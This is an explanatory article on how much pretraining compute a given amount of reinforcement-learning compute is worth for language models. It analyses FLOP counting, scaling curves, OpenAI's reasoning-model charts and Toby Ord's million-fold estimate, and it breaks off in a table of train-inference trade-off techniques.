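# Estimating the exchange rate between reinforcement learning compute and pretraining compute

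## Two kinds of training compute and how to compare them

The exchange rate between reinforcement learning (RL) compute and pretraining compute is the amount of extra pretraining compute that would improve a language model as much as a given amount of RL compute does. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A language model is a neural network that continues text, and its developers train it in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a large body of existing text. In RL, it attempts tasks and learns from the results.

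Until about September 2024, most models got roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as post-training compute, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute used in AI. Post-training is everything that follows pretraining, including RL. RL compute has grown enormously since then, so developers now have to decide how to divide compute between pretraining and RL. The published figures for how much pretraining compute a given amount of RL compute is worth seem very inconsistent, in large part because people use one name for different quantities.

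### What happens in each stage

Pretraining uses existing text, such as web pages, books and code. The developer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. An optimisation program then adjusts the network's parameters, which number in the billions, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which has learned many facts and writing styles but has had little training in solving problems. Developers track progress by the loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve.

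RL with checkable rewards starts from the base model, usually after a short round of training on worked examples. The developer supplies problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with known results or coding tasks with tests. The most common published method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* explains it in detail. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, and the checker gives each right attempt a score of 1 and each wrong one a score of 0. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, so the average score is 0.25. GRPO subtracts that average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43 here, which gives the right attempts +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The update then makes every token of the right attempts more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these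 adjusted scores. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

RL provides much sparser feedback than pretraining. A model can learn from every token in pretraining, whereas in RL it may generate thousands of tokens before receiving a single reward. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, centres on this difference.

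Inference compute, the operations that a finished model performs to answer its users, complicates the comparison. RL teaches models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and longer chains use more compute on every query. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord of Oxford estimates that RL added about 1% to the training compute of the earliest reasoning models, while most of their headline results needed about 30 times as much inference compute. Much of the improvement in a score after RL may therefore come from longer reasoning at answer time, so an exchange rate means little unless readers know whether the number of reasoning tokens stayed fixed.

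### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point addition or multiplication. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so reading or generating a token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Learning from the token also takes a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per trained token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, gives the resulting rule of thumb:

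pretraining compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a network of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mixture-of-experts networks send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, so the rule includes only the active ones.

RL involves both generating text and training on it. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small chess-playing language models through the whole pipeline and needed a common measure of compute for every stage. They count 2 FLOP per parameter per token to generate an attempt and 6 to update the model on it. Running a frozen reference copy of the model over the same tokens takes another 2, which they include because their version of GRPO penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. The total is 10, or 8 without the reference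 copy, and it applies to the tokens of the problem statement as well as those of the answer. If the 100-billion-parameter network makes ten million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, with no reference copy, RL takes 8 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ = 8 × 10²² FLOP, a little over 1% of the pretraining compute.

The 8 is less reliable than the 6. Some recipes discard every group of attempts that are all correct, so generating those tokens takes 2 FLOP per parameter but they never contribute to an update. Sometimes a second neural network grades the attempts, and its forward passes also count toward the total. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model and found that their best runs used about 72% of the FLOP to update the model when a simple program checked the answers, but only about 44% when a 7-billion-parameter network did, because the grader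 was more than twice the size of the model being trained. Two runs with the same total can therefore devote very different amounts of compute to learning, which is why Wilhelm and Kao want papers to report the breakdown along with the total.

The 6-and-2 rule also omits part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. That part grows with the length of the text, so the rule undercounts the compute used by RL on very long chains of reasoning.

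### Why equal FLOP need not mean equal GPU-hours

Developers pay for time on graphics processors (GPUs), and an RL operation takes more of that time than a pretraining operation does. *StreamRL* (2025), a paper on the engineering of RL systems, explains that memory bandwidth limits generation, while arithmetic speed limits training. During training, the network processes thousands of tokens of known text together, so the chip uses each parameter it fetches from memory for many calculations. During generation, the network produces one token at a time because each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch all the parameters again to extend an attempt by one token.

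*What is your GPU*, from the Belgian chip research centre imec, reports that Nvidia's B200 processor must perform about 280 FLOP for every byte it moves to keep its arithmetic units busy. A parameter stored in 16 bits takes up 2 bytes and requires 2 FLOP per generated token, so a chip generating a single attempt performs about 1 FLOP per byte. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it would have to generate about 280 attempts at once, and more when the memory traffic of attention is included. Attempts also finish at different times, and a few very long ones can leave most of the chips idle. *RL in the Wild* (2025) reports that RL steps take minutes and occasionally over an hour, while a step of other language-model training takes a few seconds.

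*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts FLOP into dollars using utilisation rates, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. It assumes 15–35% for pretraining. For RL, it assumes 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. GPU-hours equal FLOP divided by peak speed (in FLOP per second), utilisation and 3,600, so 10²⁴ FLOP on the chips it covers take 1.1 million GPU-hours at 25% utilisation and 2.8 million at 10%. The middles of the utilisation ranges imply that an RL FLOP takes between about two and seven times as much GPU time as a pretraining FLOP. These rates are assumptions, and the gap between the main text and the appendix shows how uncertain they are for anyone outside the companies.

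The chess experiments offer a rough check on Denain and Wu's assumption about utilisation. Shen and colleagues give a figure of about 160 GPU-hours for 2,000 RL steps on a 50-million-parameter model. Each step involved 2,048 attempts of up to 3,072 tokens, so the run needed at most about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, excluding problem statements. Chips of that type could have done nearly a hundred times as much computation in that time, which implies utilisation of about 1%. This is an extreme case, because very small models leave much of a GPU's capacity unused, but it is in the direction Denain and Wu assume.

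Figures that look comparable can therefore be in different units. Wolfe quotes a statement that RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. That percentage is a ratio of GPU-hours. In FLOP it would be about 0.5% to 2%, if the factor of two to seven is right. Shen and colleagues use FLOP as their main unit because GPU time depends on how well engineers have tuned the training system as well as on how the model learns. That is sensible for studying learning, though a company deciding how to spend its money needs the GPU-hours.

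### Why compute goes on a logarithmic axis

Pretraining loss falls with compute along a power law, loss = A × C⁻ᵖ, where C is compute and A and p are constants. The percentage drop in loss therefore depends only on the factor by which compute grows. If p were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by 11%, whether the increase was from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP or from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. If compute were plotted on an ordinary axis, nearly all of the fall in loss would be squeezed against the left edge. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal factors, and a power law appears as a straight line when both compute and loss are plotted this way. Wolfe reports that early experiments found such lines across eight orders of magnitude.

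A logarithmic axis distinguishes a constant inefficiency in RL from one that grows with scale. If RL needed 100 times as much compute as pretraining for the same improvement at every scale, its curve would sit two orders of magnitude further right, with the same slope. The slope would be flatter only if RL became less efficient as it scaled up, which can happen if attempts get longer and each verdict requires more tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that RL methods have probably become substantially more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3. If that improvement was uniform, it shifted the curve left without changing its slope.

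Benchmark scores need one more idea, because a score can't fall below zero or rise above 100%. A benchmark is a set of problems of mixed difficulty. A weak model solves almost none of them, then a whole run of middling problems comes within reach, and at the end only the hardest are left. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the score makes an S, and Epoch AI fits S-shaped curves when it infers a model's training compute from its benchmark results. One common formula, which open studies of RL also fit to their own curves, is

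score = S₀ + (A − S₀) / (1 + (M/C)^γ)

Here S₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, M the compute at which the score is halfway between them, and γ the steepness. The score rises at a rate of γ × 2.3 × (A − S₀) × f × (1 − f) per tenfold increase in compute, where f is the fraction of the gain from S₀ to A already achieved. With a starting score of 10%, a ceiling of 90% and a steepness of 0.5, the rate is 23 points per tenfold increase at the halfway point and 8 points once nine-tenths of the gain has been achieved, even though the training method is the same.

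The S is nearly straight around its middle, so a line on a logarithmic axis can fit benchmark data well for two or three factors of ten. Ord takes the straight lines in OpenAI's published charts to be the middle of a larger S. If RL and pretraining both move the model along the same S, and both slopes are measured on the same part of it, the local steepness multiplies them equally and cancels in their ratio. It doesn't cancel if the two slopes come from different parts of the curve. In the example above, that mistake alone would make the ratio wrong by a factor of nearly three.

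### Three quantities that share a name

The simplest model that has both stages in it is a sum of two logarithms:

gain = a log P + b log R

P is pretraining compute, R is RL compute, and a and b are the gains from a tenfold increase in P and R, respectively. Logarithms are base ten. People mean at least three different things when they ask what RL is worth in terms of pretraining, and each has its own formula.

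The *slope ratio*, k, compares the factors by which pretraining compute and RL compute must grow to produce the same gain. Multiplying P by F adds a × log F to the gain, and multiplying R by F to the power k adds bk × log F, so the two gains are equal when k = a/b. Ord estimates that RL needs a million-fold increase to match a hundred-fold increase in pretraining, which is a slope ratio of 3 because a million is a hundred cubed. The ratio has no units and, in this model, doesn't depend on how much compute anyone has used. It is also the same in FLOP and in GPU-hours as long as utilisation stays constant.

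The *marginal rate* compares single operations: how many further FLOP of pretraining would give the same gain as one further FLOP of RL? One more unit of RL adds b/R, up to a constant, and one more unit of pretraining adds a/P. Dividing gives

marginal rate = (b/R) / (a/P) = (P/R) / k

With the slope ratio k fixed at 3, the exchange rate falls as RL compute grows relative to pretraining compute. When RL compute is 1% of pretraining compute, the rate is 100/3, so one RL FLOP is worth about 33 pretraining FLOP. The rate is exactly 1 when RL compute is a third of pretraining compute, and 1/3 when the two are equal.

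Scaling up RL added little to total training compute at first because RL started as a small fraction of pretraining. Ord notes that a tenfold increase in RL compute from 1% of pretraining compute raises the total by only about a tenth, whereas the same increase from parity multiplies the total by 5.5. In this model, both increases produce the same performance gain.

The *average rate* is the extra pretraining compute that would have given the same gain as an entire RL stage, divided by the FLOP of that stage. Calculating it requires a nonzero starting point, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This starting point, R₀, is the small amount of RL compute below which RL has little effect. Raising RL compute from R₀ to R gives the same gain as multiplying pretraining compute, P, by (R/R₀)^(1/k), a factor known as the compute-equivalent gain. Multiplying P by this factor, subtracting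 the original P, and dividing by R gives the average rate. The table shows the results for k = 3 and R₀ = P/100,000.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Compute-equivalent gain of the RL stage | Average rate | Marginal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | about 900 | 33 |
| 33% | 32 | about 94 | 1 |
| 100% | 46 | about 45 | 0.33 |

The bottom row supports three different comparisons, all true of the same model at the same time. Each RL FLOP so far has been equivalent to 45 pretraining FLOP on average, the next RL FLOP would be equivalent to a third of a pretraining FLOP, and RL scales three times worse than pretraining when measured in factors of ten.

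The average rate is the least certain of these figures because R₀ is partly a matter of choice. If R₀ were ten times larger, the 900 in the top row would drop to about 360, while the marginal rate wouldn't change.

Epoch AI gives two of these quantities in adjacent sentences. It claims that researchers could triple post-training compute with at least as much benefit as tripling pretraining compute, which is a claim about slopes and means that k is 1 or less for the methods in question. It also claims that reasoning techniques made it possible to cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold at the same performance, which is a compute-equivalent gain for a whole stage. A tenfold gain follows from k = 3 and a thousandfold increase in RL compute, as in the top row of the table, but also from k = 1 and a tenfold increase. Calculating the slope ratio from a whole-stage gain therefore requires knowing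 how much RL compute grew.

### The best split of a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has a fixed number of FLOP and wants the largest gain. Moving one FLOP from pretraining to RL helps as long as b/R is larger than a/P and hurts once it is smaller. At the best split the two are equal, which means P/R = a/b = k, and RL's share of the total is

R / (P + R) = 1 / (1 + k)

The RL share is 25% for k = 3, compared with 50% for k = 1 and 9% for k = 10. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses the same algebra to divide compute between training and inference. If β orders of magnitude of training compute can replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute, the plan that uses the least total compute puts α/(α + β) of it into training and β/(α + β) into inference. Setting β = 1 and α = k turns these into the pretraining and RL shares, respectively.

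RL can still be worth scaling when the slope ratio is 3. By the formula, a developer who keeps RL at 25% of the budget while growing the whole budget tenfold gains (a + b) log 10, as much as a 22-fold increase in pretraining alone would deliver.

The result also holds when the curves aren't logarithmic. The local slope ratio is the gain from 1% more pretraining divided by the gain from 1% more RL, measured from the developer's current split. 1% of P is P/R times as many FLOP as 1% of R. At an optimal split, one more FLOP is worth the same in either stage, because otherwise the developer could do better by moving compute between them. So the local slope ratio there equals P/R. This requires only that the curves are smooth and that the optimal split uses some of each stage. Epoch AI makes a similar point about inference, that the trade-off only has to hold near the actual choice.

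Two things weaken the inference that a company spending equally on RL and pretraining has a local slope ratio of about 1, even if we assume the company knows what it is doing.

The optimum is very flat. With k = 3, the ideal RL share is 25%, but an even split wastes only about 12% of the budget, meaning that 88% of the budget, split ideally, would have given the same result. A company would hardly notice that loss. The waste is larger far from the optimum (about 45% at a 1% RL share), but an RL share anywhere between 10% and 50% is only weak evidence about k.

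The choice of unit is another problem. A company economises on GPU-hours, so it would set the ratio of pretraining *hours* to RL *hours* equal to k. If k = 3, the best plan gives RL 25% of the hours. That is only 14% of the FLOP if an RL FLOP takes twice as much GPU time as a pretraining FLOP, and 4.5% if it takes seven times as much. An outsider who estimates k from the FLOP shares without correcting for this will overestimate it by a factor of two in the first case and seven in the second.

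### What the model leaves out

Gains from real training level off, which a logarithm doesn't capture. Once RL has brought a model close to the best score that its tasks and base model allow, another FLOP of RL adds almost nothing to the score, and the local slope ratio grows without limit. Shen and colleagues fit straight lines to their RL runs and warn that the lines hold only over the range they measured. The formula also fails at zero RL compute, where it predicts an infinitely bad model, so it can only describe runs that are already under way.

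There is also good evidence that the two stages interact, which the sum ignores. In the chess experiments, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Pretraining therefore improves performance directly and also makes later RL more productive. A study that measures the value of pretraining on base models alone will miss the second effect and underestimate k. The simplest fix is to add a term in log P × log R, but k is then no longer a constant. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion from experiments on RL alone, finding that RL scaling depends on how the base model and the set of problems fit together as well as on total compute. The same amount of RL compute can be used on problems at the edge of the model's ability or on problems it nearly always solves, where most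 groups of attempts provide no training signal.

"Gain" is also a single number in the formula, but models have many different skills. Wilhelm and Kao found that the best way to divide an RL budget depended on whether they measured training reward, the accuracy of final answers or the quality of the reasoning. The choice of measure should matter even more when comparing pretraining with RL. A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, and no amount of practice on checkable maths problems will teach it the history of Portugal. RL can train a model to carry out long sequences of actions, such as finding and fixing a fault in a large program, that existing text seldom records from start to finish. If only one stage can teach a skill, no amount of compute spent on the other is equivalent, and k is undefined for that skill.

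## What OpenAI's charts for o1, o3 and GPT-5 show

AI companies rarely publish how a leading model's scores rose as they added RL compute. Ord's argument that RL scales poorly therefore starts from a few charts that OpenAI released with its reasoning models: two for o1 in September 2024, one for o3 in April 2025, and some comparisons between finished models, including GPT-5. The charts compare RL compute with inference compute but don't cover pretraining, for which Ord uses other sources.

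### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, has two scatter plots of accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad. Accuracy here is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a question succeeds. In one plot it rises with RL compute, and in the other with the compute the model spends thinking before it answers. Both compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers. OpenAI concluded only that performance "consistently improves" with both kinds of compute, and did not compare the slopes.

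Ord reproduces a later version of the plots with relative numbers on the axes, which confirm that each plot covers roughly a 100-fold range of compute. OpenAI has not disclosed the absolute amounts.

The o3 chart, from that model's launch video, shows o1's accuracy over a 1,000-fold increase in RL compute and o3's over a further tenfold increase, on a different version of the AIME. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI published scores and token counts but no such curve.

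### From two slopes to a rate

Ord reads the inference plot as showing that accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much compute, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. In the RL plot, accuracy rises from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much compute, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. The RL slope is a little over half the inference slope, and Ord rounds it to half.

Because the slope for RL is half the slope for inference on a logarithmic axis, the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute. A gain that takes 100 times as much inference compute therefore takes 10,000 times as much RL compute. Similarly, ten times as much RL compute gives the same gain as about three times as much inference compute. The o3 chart shows a similar slope over a longer range, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold, or 15.5 points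 per tenfold increase.

The inference slope looks fairly typical. Ord finds that Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, improves at about the same rate on another set of AIME problems, from 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute. He finds a similar rate for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. In some cases, scores level off below 80% or rise more slowly. There is much less evidence for the RL slope, since both charts come from one company and one exam.

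Small errors in reading the chart also change the result a lot, because the slope is in the exponent. At exactly 16.5 points per tenfold increase, a 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times as much RL compute, less than half of Ord's rounded figure. If the RL dots actually ran from 30% to 68%, the answer would be about 1,400, so misreading each end of a plot with few dots by two or three points changes the result threefold.

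The limits of 0% and 100% matter less. If accuracy follows an S-curve between them, the logarithm of the odds (the share of questions right divided by the share wrong) rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, which makes slopes fairer to compare. The table gives the RL increase that would match 100 times as much inference under each assumption.

| RL chart | Accuracy as a straight line | Accuracy as an S-curve |
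|---|---|---|
| o1 | about 4,300-fold | about 11,000-fold |
| o1 and o3 together | about 7,400-fold | about 4,500-fold |

The bottom row mixes two versions of the exam because its inference slope comes from the o1 plots. All four figures are still within a factor of three of one another. The RL and inference plots for o1 both lie near the middle of the S-curve.

"Inference compute" here means longer reasoning. Other ways of using it improve accuracy less for the same increase in compute. According to OpenAI, o1 averaged 74% on the AIME with one attempt per question, and 83% when the most common answer from 64 attempts was used (voting). Measured by the odds, voting's gain per tenfold increase in compute is less than half the gain in the RL plot. RL therefore scales worse than longer reasoning but, on these numbers, better than voting.

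### The evidence from token counts

Ord's other evidence comes from comparing finished models. Each can answer with more or less reasoning, so each has a curve of score against inference compute. If ten times as much RL compute raises scores as much as tripling inference compute, a model trained with ten times the RL compute should reach any given score with about a third of the tokens.

The comparison between o1 and o3 fits this pattern. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI scaled up RL by "an additional order of magnitude" in training compute, and Ord finds that o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the inference. In one respect this is better evidence than the training curves, because it compares the models at equal amounts of thinking. However, it is unclear what unit the gap is measured in. OpenAI's page labels its charts of the two models as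 cost against performance, and Ord describes o3's trend as three times cheaper. If the unit is dollars, the gap includes any difference in price per token.

The GPT-5 results cannot be used to test the rule, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL compute the model used. Ord finds that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in real software, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports better results than o3 with 50–80% fewer output tokens, which means o3 used two to five times as many. Ord writes only that the saving would fit a tenfold increase in RL compute over o3. If the increase was threefold, RL and inference would scale equally well, but if it was a hundredfold, RL would need about four times as many tenfold increases as inference does.

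The saving also depends on which points on the curves are compared. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that at high reasoning effort on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 scored 74.9% and o3 scored 69.1%, with GPT-5 using only 22% fewer tokens. This is consistent with a threefold saving at equal scores, because GPT-5 also scored higher. However, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed checking its solutions, which OpenAI says did not help o3.

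Models also become more token-efficient for reasons other than RL compute. Epoch AI points out that developers can train a model to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. It also compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Because token use fell about ninefold in those eight months, a threefold reduction between successive models is weak evidence about how much RL went into them.

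### How far the slope carries over

RL raises AIME scores by an unusually large amount. OpenAI attributes o1's improvement over o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, to further RL training. It reports that this training raised pass@1 from 44.6% to 74.4% on the AIME, but only from 73.3% to 77.3% on GPQA Diamond. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an OpenAI paper, reports a gain of about 3 points on HackerRank Astra, a set of project-style coding tasks. Applying the figure of 16 points per tenfold increase to GPQA Diamond or HackerRank Astra would badly overestimate the effect of RL.

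The ratio between the RL and inference slopes may vary less from benchmark to benchmark than either slope does, because a benchmark that gains little from RL may also gain little from longer thinking. Outsiders can't check this properly, because the only RL training curves from OpenAI that Ord knows of are for the AIME.

A change of base model could also have distorted the o3 chart. The o1 points presumably come from a single training run with one base model, but o3 may have started from a better one, and OpenAI doesn't address this on the launch page. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports that OpenAI's Nat McAleese credited o3's advantage over o1 to the larger scale of RL. He was in a position to know, but his statement doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from pretraining. If pretraining did contribute, the slope for RL alone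 is flatter than the chart suggests.

Epoch AI objects that the slope depends on the RL method, and that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute sparingly in 2024, when it was a small fraction of the total. It cites a comparison at much smaller scale in which one method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would make a 100-fold increase in RL compute as effective as a 100-fold increase in inference compute. This is a strong reason not to use the 10,000-fold figure as a forecast, though it doesn't affect the figure's accuracy as a description of o1 and o3.

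### Longer answers inside the RL curve

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over its RL training. If o1's answers grew similarly, the later dots in the RL plot come from a model that has both had more RL and thinks for longer.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of tokens for each dot. It says in the o1 post that it ran evaluations at the maximum test-time setting unless otherwise specified, which leaves the model free to think longer as training goes on. OpenAI also describes the step from o1 to o3 as an extra order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning.

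On the inference plot, scores rise 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so doubling the length of the reasoning adds about 9 points and tripling it adds about 14. If o1's reasoning doubled in length each time RL compute grew tenfold, more than half of the RL slope would come from extra inference compute, and if it tripled, nearly all of the slope would.

The token comparison is hard to reconcile with that. It implies that ten times as much RL adds about 14 points when the amount of thinking is held fixed. If answers had also tripled in length, the RL plot should have climbed by nearly 30 points per tenfold increase, but it climbed by about 16. Perhaps o1's answers hardly lengthened over the range OpenAI plotted, or perhaps some of o3's advantage at equal thinking came from something other than the amount of RL, such as better training problems or a better base model. OpenAI's remark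 about inference-time reasoning makes explanations of this kind plausible for o3, but the published data aren't enough to confirm them.

Longer answers also flatten the curve, because each step of RL then takes more compute. Suppose that answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against compute is half what it would be with answers of constant length. Part of RL's poor scaling may therefore come from teaching the model to think at length.

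An experiment can separate these effects by testing saved copies of the model from different stages of training, each at several token limits. *T1* (2025), a study of an openly documented reasoning model, plots AIME accuracy at limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, with separate curves for the model before RL and at four stages during it. The o1 plots resemble one row and one column of a grid of training stages and token limits.

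### Whether RL or longer reasoning gets the credit

Ord goes further and argues that most of the gain from turning a base model into a reasoning model comes from the longer reasoning. The evidence comes from two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and its predecessor, commonly called Claude Sonnet 3.6. Ord assumes that Anthropic built 3.7 by applying RL to 3.6.

Ord plots scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens. Sonnet 3.7's results at different reasoning lengths fall close to a straight line, and Sonnet 3.6, which writes far fewer tokens, sits slightly below the low end of that line. The vertical gap between Sonnet 3.6 and the line is the gain from RL at equal length. The rest of the rise to Sonnet 3.7's best score comes from thinking longer, up to about 30 times longer on the hardest tier of MATH, a set of competition problems.

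| Benchmark | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI analyzed the same two models and estimated a split closer to half and half, but it counted Sonnet 3.7 with thinking switched off as a model without extra reasoning, even though that version still produced about twice as much text as Sonnet 3.6. Ord's assumption about the base model probably doesn't weaken the argument, because if Sonnet 3.7 had a better base than 3.6, some of the small gain at equal length would come from pretraining, and RL's share would be even smaller.

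Readers who disputed Ord's conclusion replied that RL is what makes the longer reasoning useful. Ord counts the gain from RL first and the gain from the extra tokens second, and the reverse order could give them very different shares. If Anthropic had let Sonnet 3.6 write 30 times as much and its score on the MATH problems had risen by 5 points, RL would account for the other 29 of the 34 points. The comparison has no data on a model with long answers but without the RL, so it can't show how much the tokens contribute by themselves.

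Ord accepts that RL unlocked the productive use of long reasoning. But he argues that RL doesn't offer a way to keep improving at a constant cost per answer, because a developer pays for RL once and for reasoning tokens with every query. Epoch AI largely agrees about the mechanism. Harder tasks often need more steps, and more RL doesn't seem to increase the number of steps the model can do in each pass through the network. But Epoch AI adds that RL also enables some tasks that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of inference.

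Programming contests offer some support for that. OpenAI gave o1 further RL on coding problems and entered the result, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that o1-ioi generated 10,000 candidate solutions for each part of each problem and scored 213 points with the permitted 50 submissions per problem. It passed the gold-medal threshold of about 360 only when OpenAI relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions. A version of o3, trained with far more RL, later scored 396 on the same problems with about 1,000 candidates and 50 submissions per problem. Because o3 made far fewer attempts, its higher score is hard to attribute to extra inference compute. However, each attempt may have been longer, and OpenAI chose which of o3's solutions to submit by taking those that used the most reasoning compute.

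The value of RL compute therefore depends on whether customers will pay for more tokens. A company that must keep its answers the same length gets only the first column of gains in the table above. A company whose customers will pay for 30 times as many tokens gets both columns, though without the RL those extra tokens might have been worth little to them.

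## The estimate that RL needs a million-fold increase to match a hundred-fold pretraining increase

OpenAI's charts compare RL with inference, so Ord needs a second exchange rate, between inference and pretraining, to compare RL with pretraining. He takes it from Jones (2021), a study of programs that play a board game, and from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), in which Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI survey techniques for making this trade-off. Combining the two rates, Ord estimates that RL compute has to grow a million-fold to give the same gain as a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute.

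The hundred-fold figure comes from OpenAI's GPT models. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the model before. The estimate is therefore how much RL compute would have to increase to match another step of that size through RL alone.

### Two rates multiplied together

Ord reads both works as estimating that 100 times as much training compute gives the same capability as roughly 1,000 times as much inference compute. That is three tenfold increases in inference for two in training, or 1.5 for each one. On OpenAI's charts, RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, so the 1,000-fold increase in inference becomes a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL. The slope ratio is 1.5 × 2 = 3. In general,

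k = i × r

where i is the number of tenfold increases in inference that match one in pretraining, and r is the number of tenfold increases in RL that match one in inference. To match a 100-fold increase in pretraining, RL compute has to grow by a factor of 100 to the power k.

Ord presents the result as an educated guess. The multiplication works only if "inference" means the same thing in both rates and the slopes hold over the whole range. The second condition is doubtful. At 30 points per tenfold increase, 1,000 times as much inference would add 90 points on the AIME. An S-curve through the same data would rise from 11% to 89%, nearly the whole exam. OpenAI's RL charts cover a 10,000-fold increase, so the estimate also extends their trend by a factor of 100.

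### What Jones measured

In Hex, two players take turns claiming six-sided cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. Jones trained versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, on boards of different sizes. Jones mainly wanted to predict the results of experiments that need a lot of compute from ones that need little, and performance at a fixed amount of compute fell predictably as the board grew.

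AlphaZero uses compute during training and also during a game, when it searches through possible continuations before each move. A program with less training can make up for it by searching more. The paper's abstract mentions this trade-off without a number, but the main text reports that ten times as much training compute is worth about 15 times as much compute during play.

Two such steps give 15 × 15 = 225, less than a quarter of the 1,000 that Ord uses. With r still at 2, the slope ratio would be 2.35, and a 100-fold increase in pretraining would match a 50,000-fold increase in RL, a twentieth of the million-fold estimate.

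A more serious problem is that AlphaZero has no pretraining stage. All of its training is RL, so the figure of 15 compares RL with inference, as OpenAI's charts do, but the results differ. In Hex, ten times as much RL was worth 15 times as much inference. For o1 and o3, it was worth about three times as much inference. In the formula, r was about 0.85 for Hex and about 2 for OpenAI's models.

The Hex results don't refute the charts, because RL on Hex differs a lot from RL on reasoning models. A game of Hex can't have more moves than the board has cells, so the attempts can't keep getting longer. AlphaZero also learns from the result of its search at every move, while a reasoning model may get one reward after thousands of tokens. But Jones gives no support for the claim that a 100-fold increase in *pretraining* equals a 1,000-fold increase in inference, so Villalobos and Atkinson are the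 only source for it.

### What Villalobos and Atkinson measured

Villalobos and Atkinson collected results on several techniques that let a developer use more compute in training and less in inference, or the reverse. Epoch AI's article on this tradeoff reproduces their table, which lists the largest saving each technique allows, in factors of ten. Dividing a technique's inference span by its training span gives i, and doubling i gives the slope ratio that would follow from Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts.

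| Technique | Span in training | Span in inference | i | Slope ratio if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller network on more text | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Searching ahead in games | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Removing parameters after training | about 1 | about 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Many attempts, costly to check | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 2.9 |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Chain of thought | no estimate | no estimate | – | – |

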